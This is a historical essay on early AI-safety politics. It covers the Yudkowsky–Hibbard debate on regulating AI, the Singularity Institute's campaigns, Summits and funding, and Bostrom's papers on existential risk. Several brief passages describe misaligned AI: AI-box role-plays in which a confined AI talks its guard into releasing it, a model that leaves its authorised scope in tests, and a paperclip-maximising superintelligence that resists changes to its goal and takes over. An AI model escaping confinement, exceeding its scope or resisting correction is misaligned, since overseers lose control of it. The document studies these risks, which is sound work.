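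Yudkowsky described the tenfold figure as a prediction of his own theory, and he had no finished AI to test it on. Much of his policy depended on this figure, because if safety takes far more resources, careful projects lose the race and persuading people to be careful is not enough.

### Yudkowsky's objections to regulation

Yudkowsky expected lawmakers to choose rules that sounded strict but did not work. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory design feature was for something "unbreakable" or "absolute", like Asimov's laws. People who imagine that an AI naturally wants to dominate them would see any freedom to revise its goals as a loophole, but his own design depended on that freedom. A law requiring permanent goals would produce something closer to the machine that insists on painting cars green.

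He had a similar objection to a review board of distinguished scientists. Such a board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it would impose its ideas on all the others. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers, who he thought would run the most advanced projects and be most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He also thought an official theory, even his own, would be harder to improve once political influence had replaced open argument.

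Yudkowsky did not think a court could check compliance either. An inspector can see whether a self-copying device has an encrypted blueprint, as the Foresight guidelines recommended. With more effort, an inspector might establish that an AI treated its programmers' statements as evidence. But nobody could verify that the programmers had avoided fooling themselves when they explained its goals to it. Yudkowsky compared this with a law requiring modular code, meaning code built from self-contained parts. Such a law could make programmers who did not understand modularity write code that looked modular, but probably not code that was actually modular. He thought informal pressure from people who understood the subject would work better.

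Yudkowsky set a high standard for a law. He wanted courts to be able to verify compliance, and he wanted compliance to guarantee a Friendly AI. Brake standards save lives without preventing every crash. A rule that stopped only the most reckless projects could also be useful, unless it hindered the careful ones. Yudkowsky thought it would, and remarked that fear of technology had prevailed over numerical evidence in much clearer engineering questions, but he gave no example.

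### Yudkowsky's objections to relinquishment

Joy had written that "we" must give up the dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we", and that if it could agree not to develop AI, it could much more easily end world hunger. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", because they could transform the world once anyone developed them. He argued that a ban on human cloning might succeed by keeping cloning rare and expensive, but a ban on AI would fail if one party ignored it. As computing became cheaper, AI would come within reach of countries that defied the ban, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone who hoped to halt computing worldwide should first abolish nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

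He thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban. Academics would no longer be able to spread the theory of Friendly AI, projects would work out of public view, and the lead would pass to countries or groups that were less likely to care about safety. Even an unsuccessful campaign could persuade people that AI was evil, making it harder for the institute to explain its ideas.

Yudkowsky argued that a ban would delay AI by a few years, but that somebody who had defied it would then build the first one. Whether the delay is worth that outcome depends on how much safer a law-abiding builder would be. In 2001 he thought the difference could be large, because making an AI Friendly would add little to the work of building one and the best researchers could probably manage it. If nobody knows how to make an AI Friendly, it matters much less who builds it, and the delay is worth more.

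### Selective support

Selective support did not need a political majority. The institute ran its own Friendly AI project, urged other projects to adopt its ideas and circulated the book. Each new supporter could help a little immediately, whereas a law has no effect until its supporters have enough power to pass it. But selective support does not stop anyone from building unsafe AI, so it protects people only if a Friendly project finishes first or the other leading projects choose to be careful. They would be much less likely to be careful if safety were expensive.

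### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard put politics first in his critique of 9 May 2003. He expected individual researchers to have the crucial ideas, and thought many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But rich organisations would get those ideas by hiring the researchers, buying their work or reading it once it was published, or governments would seize the work, as had happened with encryption research in the 1970s. He expected the dangerous AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not researchers' $5,000 desktop machines, and to form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Their owners would give them values that served the owners, such as profit or military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could force governments to regulate these organisations, through an agency that monitored AI projects. He compared such regulation with the rules on cars, household chemicals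 and pollution.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to profit would not understand AI well enough to get what it asked for. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone able to give an AI the values they chose could also give it fair ones, he argued, and he found it hard to believe that a person with such understanding would do anything so "small and mean".

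That last claim is the weakest, because people who know how to act fairly often don't, especially when an employer is paying them. His point about accidents doesn't depend on it, since the owner's intentions hardly matter if nobody can control the machine.

Yudkowsky also told Hibbard that he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them. This is a strong argument against regulation, but it also counts against the institute's own *Guidelines*. If they help only researchers who could have written them, urging other projects to adopt them achieves little.

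He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that AIs were merely powerful tools, that there would be no hard takeoff, and that officials could tell from a design whether an AI was safe. Hibbard denied saying that AIs would serve only short-term goals or that safe AI would be easy. He pointed out that officials already regulated the design and operation of nuclear power stations. He thought regulators should examine an AI's initial values, and that its learning and reasoning needed only to be accurate.

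On 26 May Hibbard argued that regulation was the best of several bad choices. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a ban on AI was impossible, because people would want the wealth it produced and outlaws would build it anyway. But he thought that without regulation, the probability of an unsafe AI was close to 1. Outlaw projects would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, while a government project could draw on a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion.

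Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, so the public would have time to demand regulation. He did not want it yet, because he thought it would be counterproductive before any project had made a breakthrough. The two men therefore disagreed less about what to do in 2003 than about what would happen once machines became intelligent, since in a hard takeoff a law passed only after a breakthrough would come too late.

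### A draft regulation

Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no supporter of AI regulation had yet met this challenge.

Hibbard replied on 29 May with a draft regulation. Any machine that learned and could perform about 10^15 operations a second or more would have to have human happiness as its only initial value, as he had proposed in his 2001 book. Experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognised happiness. He chose the threshold to exempt weather forecasting and similar work but cover anything much more intelligent than a person. The large computer centre he gave as an example performed 4 × 10^13 operations a second, a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

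The strict version of regulation would let only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project build such machines. The milder version would also license private projects, place government inspectors in their design teams and require the designers to prove compliance. Hibbard observed that computer chips were everywhere but chip factories were not. Manufacturers could design powerful chips to stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate, or sell them only to inspected centres. Treaties would ban military use of the largest learning machines, with international inspectors like those for nuclear energy.

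Hibbard suggested limiting unrestricted chips to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold, which is 10^12 or 10^11 operations a second. If chips had doubled in speed every two years from Yudkowsky's 2001 figure, ordinary ones would have passed the lower limit in about 2014 and the higher one in about 2021, so a regulator would have had to keep revising the limits. Hibbard also admitted that a project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second and so escape the rule.

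Yudkowsky raised his objection about tiny mannequins in his reply to this draft. Hibbard quoted him on 30 May as also writing that he would prohibit Hibbard's design if he were inclined to pass regulations. Yudkowsky added that democracy conferred "the illusion of infallibility" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and left readers to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute.

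Hibbard's rule about happiness supports Yudkowsky's fear that a law would make a bad theory compulsory, since a law passed in 2003 would have required a design that Hibbard had given up by 2006. Hibbard's limits on computing don't have this problem, because an inspector can measure computing power without any theory of Friendliness. Yudkowsky had called the largest computers the most dangerous, because people might use them to build an AI by brute force without understanding it. But in the passages Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky attacked the rule about happiness and did not discuss the limits on computing.

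Hibbard raised the subject again in May 2006, before the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006), he complained that no speaker would argue for regulation. Later that day he sent the organisers *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the institute meant to build an AI first and "take over the world before governments have time to react" and, if not, how it would enforce its design without government action.

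### Brad Sherman and the 2003 hearing

Congress had already begun to discuss superhuman intelligence. Hibbard mentioned in his critique that members of the SL4 mailing list had discussed testimony before "Congressman Brad Sherman's committee". He probably meant the House Science Committee's hearing of 9 April 2003 on the social effects of nanotechnology. Sherwood Boehlert was the chairman, but Sherman, a California Democrat, later cited the hearing himself.

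Ray Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute testified to the U.S. House of Representatives. Peterson argued, much as Yudkowsky had about AI, that law-abiding countries that delayed nanotechnology would "relinquish the lead to others". She also argued that a large project would be easy to monitor if it began soon, whereas better tools would later let people work in places that were hard to monitor. The chemist Vicki Colvin wanted 5 per cent of nanotechnology research money to go to studying its social, ethical and environmental effects. The political theorist Langdon Winner proposed panels of ordinary citizens.

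The next month Sherman tried to write a 5 per cent requirement into a nanotechnology bill, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. He called the technology "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology". The committee accepted a milder amendment from him, which SpaceNews also listed, making clear that research on social and ethical concerns included the possible development of non-human intelligence. The committee asked for study and proposed nothing like Asimov's laws. This is only slight evidence against Yudkowsky's low opinion of Congress, because ordering a study is much easier than writing binding rules.

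In *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2007 speech that was later updated, Sherman (2007) recalled a consensus among the expert witnesses that computers would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, or about 2028. "Consensus" seems too strong, because Winner had testified that he doubted anyone knew enough to judge the competing predictions about nanotechnology. Sherman hoped to separate intelligence from ambition. He said his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He had urged DARPA, the American military's research agency, to develop useful computers that lacked self-awareness, or at least ambition.

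Yudkowsky's argument about convergent subgoals suggests that this would not be easy, because these subgoals do not depend on a survival instinct. Sherman kept raising the subject, and brought the same warning to the House science committee in *Engineered Intelligence* (2019).

### The institute turns to governments

By 2010 the institute had moved a little towards government action. Yudkowsky and colleagues still thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, because AI promised large benefits and competitive advantages. But they also called for research on international cooperation to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected a careless rival to gain little from ignoring safety.

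The larger change had come by 2023–2024, when the institute, by then called MIRI, had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication in 2023, though it continued some technical research. It advocated an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better and could secure them against misuse. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the danger of building superintelligence with current methods.

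This position is close to the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had called impossible, although the halt would be conditional. It goes further than Hibbard's proposal, which would have let AI continue under regulation. It makes sense once nobody expects the law-abiding builder to succeed, because a ban would then hold back no safer project. Yudkowsky's change of mind on that point does not make a halt easier to enforce. Countries would still need a way to detect large AI projects, probably including limits on computing and inspections like those Hibbard had proposed in 2003.

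### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 people who ran leading AI companies began to make similar arguments. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). These evaluators resemble Hibbard's inspectors, except that the companies volunteered for them. A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

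The American government did not take this up. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary (*'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026).

### How Yudkowsky's premises have fared

Competition has made slowing down as difficult as Yudkowsky predicted. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Yudkowsky also expected AI to come within reach of a lone hacker, but a small number of companies with enormous computer centres build the most advanced systems, as Hibbard expected. This makes the builders easier to find than Yudkowsky assumed,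 although a company that releases a trained model for anyone to copy gives up this advantage.

The forecast about programming effort looks much too optimistic. Nobody has built a Friendly superintelligence, so nobody can measure how much work safety adds. But the institute worked on the problem for more than twenty years and then asked governments to halt AI because researchers did not understand it well enough. Others might still succeed, but the institute's failure is hard to reconcile with an estimate that safety would add little work.

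Yudkowsky's trust in the brightest researchers also looks misplaced. Some of the people leading the most advanced projects now want outside evaluators and a slower pace, so they apparently do not think talent alone will solve the problem.

His claim about computing is partly right. Far more computing power has helped AI systems become much better at describing what people value, which is part of what he called acquisition. It has not made them reliably act on those values. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

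The case against regulation is still unsettled, since the main American agreement is voluntary. Yudkowsky was right that no court could certify an AI as Friendly, because nobody has a test for that. But developers can find evidence that a system is unsafe, as OpenAI did, and a regulator could act on a failed test even if passing the test did not guarantee safety.

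## Film tie-ins, conferences and donors

In 2001 Yudkowsky recommended a policy of selective support, which depended on winning people over a few at a time. In its first years the Singularity Institute did this mostly among transhumanists, on their mailing lists and at their conferences. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 that there would be no television fad about AI, but by 2004 the institute wanted publicity. It tied a website to a Hollywood film that year and started a yearly conference in 2006. A few rich donors, several of them technology entrepreneurs, paid for much of its growth.

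### "3 Laws Unsafe"

20th Century Fox released *I, Robot* on 16 July 2004. The film borrowed its title and some characters from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots obey three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

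The institute had been looking for helpers since May. In an appeal copied in the blog post *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), it promised to keep picking the laws apart, as Asimov himself had, and to encourage "critical, technical thinking" about whether they could make an AI moral. The day before the film opened, the institute's executive director announced the website in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), which listed articles by several authors, a weekly poll, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. He called the film's constraints "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI and contrasted them with the institute's aim, a mind that was "humane in nature".

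In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had drawn this contrast between fixed restraints and good goals that people can still correct. The ranking of the laws also causes trouble. Suppose a man asks his robot for the car keys, and his drive to work carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury. Because the first law outranks the second, even that small chance overrides his order, so the robot keeps the keys. The same reasoning would allow it to keep him indoors for life. Deleting the first law's clause about inaction does not help much. In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", a character points out that a robot without that clause could drop a heavy weight over someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then decide not to. The film shows something close to the first problem, since its central computer concludes that it must take control of people to protect them.

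These are good reasons not to build an AI on Asimov's laws, but they are not evidence that the institute had anything better. Emerson wrote that its approach used "advanced technical research", but Yudkowsky had not yet worked out how to specify any goal safely.

On the day of the release, the technology news site Slashdot placed the notice at the top of Carr's film review, *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, which drew 639 comments. The blog Boing Boing and the Foresight Institute also published it. All three used Emerson's wording almost unchanged, so they were passing on publicity rather than reporting on the campaign. On Physics Forums, a discussion site, a user called Ontoplankton recommended the website's articles and asked for opinions.

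Most of the Slashdot readers discussed the film. One of those who discussed the laws objected that the campaign was repeating Asimov, who had written about a hundred stories on how the laws go wrong. Another answered that many people took the laws seriously and had never read the stories. A former employee of an industrial robot company wrote that in practice the third law took priority over the second, because people kept giving robots orders that would wreck them.

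Several programmers thought the laws would fail at an earlier point, because engineers who could not yet write software free of simple memory errors had little hope of writing three such abstract rules correctly. One reader imagined a bug that multiplied the rule against harming people by a negative number, which would make the robot try to kill as many people as it could. In May, Tymes (2004) had made a related point on the Extropians' list, in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, that the laws are in human language, whose meanings shift, while a basic command such as "and" keeps the same meaning in a computer language for decades.

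Many people who read about technology saw the institute's name through the campaign. It is unknown how many of them read the articles or changed their minds.

Between 2002 and 2005, Yudkowsky held three role-plays in which he played a confined AI, and Timelines records that the person playing its guard let it out each time.

### Seven Singularity Summits

In 2004 and 2005 the institute sponsored TransVision, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, where most of the audience already knew its ideas. In May 2006 it held a more prominent event, the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University. It organised the summit with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the co-founder and former chief executive of PayPal, and repeated it every year until 2012.

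| Year | Date | Place | Listed speakers | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May | Stanford University | 14 | Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter, Bill McKibben |
| 2007 | 8–9 September | Palace of Fine Arts Theatre, San Francisco | 20 | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro |
| 2008 | 25 October | Montgomery Theater, San Jose | 17 | Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner, John Horgan |
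| 2009 | 3–4 October | 92nd Street Y, New York | 24 | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Anna Salamon |
| 2010 | 14–15 August | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | 19 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi |
| 2011 | 15–16 October | New York | 25 | David Ferrucci, Ken Jennings, Jaan Tallinn |
| 2012 | 13–14 October | Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | 20 | Daniel Kahneman, Temple Grandin, Peter Norvig |

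At first the institute paid for the Summits out of donations. The best account of the Summits' finances is *SIAI* (2011), in which a member of LessWrong, the institute's online forum, examined the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. He had no connection with the institute when he began and decided to donate to it by the end. He found that the 2007 Summit cost $101,577 and that admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge fees and accept sponsors.

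In 2009 the Summit brought in $194,686 before costs. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database of tax filings, lists $158,891 in programme income for 2010. If all of it came from the Summit, as in earlier years, the Summit's income fell. *SIAI* reports that the 2010 Summit was the first to make a surplus, though its writer did not yet have the 2010 filing. If that is right too, costs must have fallen by more than income. In August 2011 the institute wrote only that the Summit was "beginning to yield a profit".

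Attendance is also uncertain. The Singularity Institute claimed more than 600 attendees and 22 speakers for the 2010 Summit, three more speakers than the published list contains. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) put the usual attendance at about 1,000, although no Summit had taken place in between and the 2010 event was the largest so far, according to *SIAI*. The two attendance figures can hardly both be right, and 600 is the safer one because it refers to a particular conference. *SIAI* estimates that recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people.

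### What the audiences heard

Most of the time at the Summits went to subjects other than an AI's goals. In 2009, the year with the best record of the institute's own talks, three of the 24 speakers are known to have addressed safety or risk. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, gave two talks, one on shaping the intelligence explosion and one on the value of finding out what matters. Ben Goertzel spoke on "beneficial" AGI, and Yudkowsky on how errors of judgement affect people's thinking about giant risks. The philosopher David Chalmers probably touched on the subject too, and other speakers may have.

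The 2007 meeting may have come closer to the institute's concerns. Its speakers included Yudkowsky, Omohundro on self-improving AI, and J. Storrs Hall and Wendell Wallach, who both wrote about giving machines a conscience. These four made up a fifth of the speakers. Yudkowsky was not on the 2008 speaker list.

By 2010 the programme had spread well beyond computing. About two thirds of the listed speakers worked mainly on something other than AI, such as regrowing tissue, resuscitating patients or studying the minds of parrots. One was the magician James Randi, who exposed frauds. The 2011 speakers included Ken Jennings, the quiz champion whom IBM's computer Watson had just beaten, and David Ferrucci, who led the team that built Watson. Visitors could attend these talks without learning that the organiser thought AI might kill everyone.

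*SIAI* justified such a programme with an argument borrowed from Yudkowsky, who had ranked ideas about the future by how far they go beyond what a listener already accepts. Ideas one level beyond produce enthusiasm, two levels a strong reaction, three levels fear, and four "can get you burned at the stake". On this theory, a cheerful conference about technology moves people up a level or so, after which the danger of AI shocks them less. Experts who had privately worried about it could then work on it without embarrassment.

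There is some evidence for this. The institute's *Strategic Plan* named Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller as speakers who had gone on to do important work related to its mission. Chalmers is the clearest case, since in 2010 he published a long philosophical paper on the intelligence explosion, including what values to give an AI. Omohundro is a weaker case because he was already working on the subject when he spoke.

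In February 2011, in an exchange that Open Philanthropy (2011) has made public, a GiveWell reviewer told the institute that many impressive people were loosely connected with it, for example as Summit speakers, but that "few explicitly endorse your mission". In June 2010, GiveWell had titled a post about the institute "Singularity Summit", though the post's author knew of the institute only from two blogs and a conversation with its president, Michael Vassar.

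The institute's *Strategic Plan* lists press coverage in *TIME*, National Public Radio, *Scientific American*, *Forbes*, *Wired* and the *New York Times*. The *San Francisco Chronicle* titled its article on the first Summit "Smarter than thou?", and the technology site CNET wrote in 2007 about "coming to grips with intelligent machines". Both articles, cited in the Wikipedia copy *Singularity Institute*, were previews published the day before a Summit opened. *TIME*'s article of February 2011 was called "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", which is Kurzweil's message more than Yudkowsky's.

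Some of the coverage was hostile. In the *New York Times* in 2010, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier warned that belief in the Singularity had become something like a religion. The plan quotes his remark that these were "ideas with tremendous currency in Silicon Valley", which the institute presented as a sign of its influence. Some of the institute's supporters also disliked its association with the Singularity. They complained that outsiders confused its work with Kurzweil's forecasts, and that the word "singularity" made people think of cranks.

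On balance, the Summits spread enthusiasm for the Singularity more than they spread the argument about an AI's goals. They helped the institute mainly by bringing people together. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind, and a meeting with Thiel around that event led to the company's first investment.

### Income and donors

The institute had very little money in its first years. For 2002, 2003 and 2004 it filed the short version of the charity tax return, which was then limited to organisations with receipts below $100,000 a year. It ended 2004 with about $32,000. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and by salary from 2006.

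| Year | Income | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Under $100,000 a year | Yudkowsky |
| 2004 | Under $100,000 | Tyler Emerson becomes executive director and Michael Anissimov advocacy director |
| 2007 | At least $323,000, from three donors | Ben Goertzel becomes director of research |
| 2009 | About $627,000 | Emerson leaves and Michael Vassar becomes president |
| 2010 | $914,898 | Four resident researchers, up from three |
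| 2011 | $946,356 | Luke Muehlhauser becomes executive director |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | Vassar leaves |

The growth began when Thiel offered to match other people's gifts made from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, up to a total of $100,000. The drive reached that limit, so it raised $200,000, at least twice the institute's income in any year from 2002 to 2004. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers a few days before the drive ended.

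In May 2007 the institute announced a larger challenge, with $400,000 in matching funds. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) named Thiel as the backer and mentioned an accompanying ten-minute video of interviews. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reported that Kurzweil had joined the board of directors at about the same time. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, Thiel provided half of the matching funds, which would be $200,000, but *SIAI* records a gift of only $125,000 from him that year. He may have paid the rest later, or the drive may have fallen short. Robert F. Zahra Jr gave $123,000 in 2007, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Live Forever Club puts Thiel's total giving at more than $1.6 million but does not explain how it reached that sum.

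Small donors mattered more than the size of their gifts suggests. An American organisation can most simply keep its tax status as a public charity by showing that at least a third of its support comes from the public. Each donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 per cent of its total support.

Suppose a charity receives $700,000 from one investor and $300,000 in small gifts. It can count only $20,000 of the investor's money, which brings its public support to $320,000 out of $1 million, or 32 per cent, and it fails the test. Another $20,000 in small gifts would raise the share to just over 33.3 per cent, and it would pass. Around 2011 the institute was telling supporters that it was short of public support in this sense. Its matching drives therefore gave people a reason to donate and also allowed the institute to accept more from big donors.

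In December 2010 Thiel used the same method to raise money for eight organisations at once. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* describes the event, which supported groups including the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and Humanity Plus, the new name of the World Transhumanist Association. Thiel offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter guessed that 200 people came, so the Singularity Institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching funds from Thiel.

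The next challenge brought in Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the internet telephone company Skype, who would matter as a donor for much longer. In MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), he and Edwin Evans, the chief executive of a start-up that made mobile applications, promised to match gifts up to $125,000 between 21 December 2010 and 20 January 2011. The announcement was for people interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the most expected good for each dollar given. In 2000 the institute had asked for money to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology could kill everyone, and now it was also appealing to donors who compared charities. Tallinn's own reason was closer to the old one. He said that machines would replace people as the most intelligent species this century, and that people had only one chance to get the change right.

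MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) reported that donors had given the full $125,000, making $250,000 for the year's work. That equalled about a quarter of the institute's 2011 income.

A matching offer can seem more effective than it is, because the rich donor might have given the money anyway. Still, the institute's income was at least nine times as high in 2010 as in 2004, and more than four fifths of the 2010 total came from donations. But even in 2012, its income was less than 2 per cent of the $100 million Yudkowsky had once hoped for.

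### The theft

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that someone had been stealing from the institute. The institute reported a loss of $118,803 for the year, nearly a fifth of its income. A police report in December had put the loss at $51,000, so the institute presumably found more missing later. Timelines attributes the theft to a contractor in one entry and to two former employees in another. The institute hired Willey Labenz that December as chief compliance officer, partly because of her discovery, and she produced the Summits from 2010 to 2012.

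The institute pressed criminal charges and said little publicly during the case. By 2011 its board members could check the bank accounts at any time, and they reviewed transactions at monthly meetings. Three of the five members were major recent donors, which gave them good reason to monitor the money. The other two, Vassar and Yudkowsky, were employees of the institute.

Readers of *SIAI* argued about what the theft implied. One called it embarrassing that an organisation devoted to saving humanity from a new kind of risk had fallen victim to an ordinary one. Another thought that stealing code was not much harder than stealing money, and that donors should demand protection against industrial spies before the institute did any serious work on AGI. Others replied that Yudkowsky's AI research was separate from the office that ran the Summit, and that he was more often accused of too much secrecy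 than too little. The institute also had no AI worth stealing at the time. But the second reader's point applies to any group that plans to build something dangerous, because failing to control who can spend its money is some evidence of how well it would control everything else.

The 2011 plan promised independent audits of the accounts, five independent board members, and published policies on whistleblowers and conflicts of interest.

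### The sale of the Summit

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had founded the university, a Californian organisation, in 2008 to teach business people and students about fast-moving technologies, and both had spoken at Summits. Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale, wrote that the Summit "was always off-topic" for the institute and suited the buyer better.

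The price paid for the Summit is not public. The institute's tax filings show $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, and since it owned little else of value, much of this probably came from that sale. Its programme income fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013. The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013, and in April announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its old form.

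## The Future of Humanity Institute and the smaller groups

The Singularity Institute looked for supporters on mailing lists and at conferences, while Nick Bostrom brought many of the same ideas into academia. He published papers on existential risk and on the goals of a superintelligent machine in 2002 and 2003, and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Several smaller groups also took an interest in AI, but only Ben Goertzel's made it the main subject, with the aim of building it.

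### Bostrom's paper on existential risk

Bostrom presented his first paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and he thanked Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and Bill Joy for their comments. He was working at Yale when the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in March 2002.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, genocide is terminal for one people, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is global and terminal. A brutal world empire that lasted ten years would not count, since humanity could recover from it.

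He argued that people are badly prepared for such risks. They learned to deal with fires, epidemics and wars by living through them, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Protection against extinction also benefits every country and all later generations, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
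|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
| Crunch | People survive but never develop much further | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Civilisation advances, but only into a narrow and poor version of what was possible | A superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals |
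| Whimper | An advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value | Competition favours minds that spend nothing on anything but competing |

Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine that kills people to solve a mathematical problem, resembled Yudkowsky's about the Riemann Hypothesis. Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which was thus cited in an academic journal within a year of its April 2001 draft. He listed the bangs roughly in order of probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people live, but ahead of an engineered virus. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of about human ability extremely unlikely.

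Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. The figure was his own judgement. He described how to add up the chances of separate disasters and discussed indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of aliens, but did not derive the figure from either. He gave no date, so a reader cannot tell how much of the risk belongs to the next century. His argument does not depend much on the number, because he thought even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious attention.

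Bostrom recommended a policy he called differential technological development, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It resembles the selective support that Yudkowsky recommended in 2001, but Yudkowsky wanted only to speed up the technology he preferred, not to slow down others. Bostrom doubted that a complete ban could hold, but he wanted countries to regulate nanotechnology together if it became dangerous. He thought they might have to use force against a country that refused to join, even before it had attacked anyone.

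Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential disaster. If one policy left a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and another left 11 per cent but ended poverty twenty years earlier, maxipok would favour the first, however many poor people the second would help. He accepted that people have other moral aims and meant the rule mainly as a guide to priorities.

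A later critique, the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* in the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for an existential risk far too high, so that events causing mass suffering worldwide fall into a lesser category. Bostrom had written that a risk can be endurable without being acceptable. But the classification matters in practice, because under his maxipok rule preventing extinction takes priority over preventing such events when the two compete for money.

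### The paperclip example

Bostrom turned to the machine's goals in his second paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Deep Blue did not qualify, because it could only play chess. He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, since reaching human level would be the harder part.

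Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change this goal, and it would turn first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In his version, a well-meaning team gives the machine this goal by mistake. Retellings often add a factory owner who asks an AI to increase output. The goal is deliberately silly, to show that a highly intelligent machine need not have sensible aims.

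Bostrom therefore wanted the machine's top goal to be friendliness, and cited Yudkowsky for the term. Like Yudkowsky, he argued that a friendly machine would refuse to change its goals. He admitted that this argument does not clearly apply to people, whose many competing drives may not include a top goal. He saw this as a reason to build a superintelligence with one explicit top goal.

Bostrom also worried about a "false utopia", a future that looks good at first but has lost something essential to human life. If the machine's top goal led there, it would defend that goal as firmly as a good one. Yudkowsky had tried to solve this problem in 2001.

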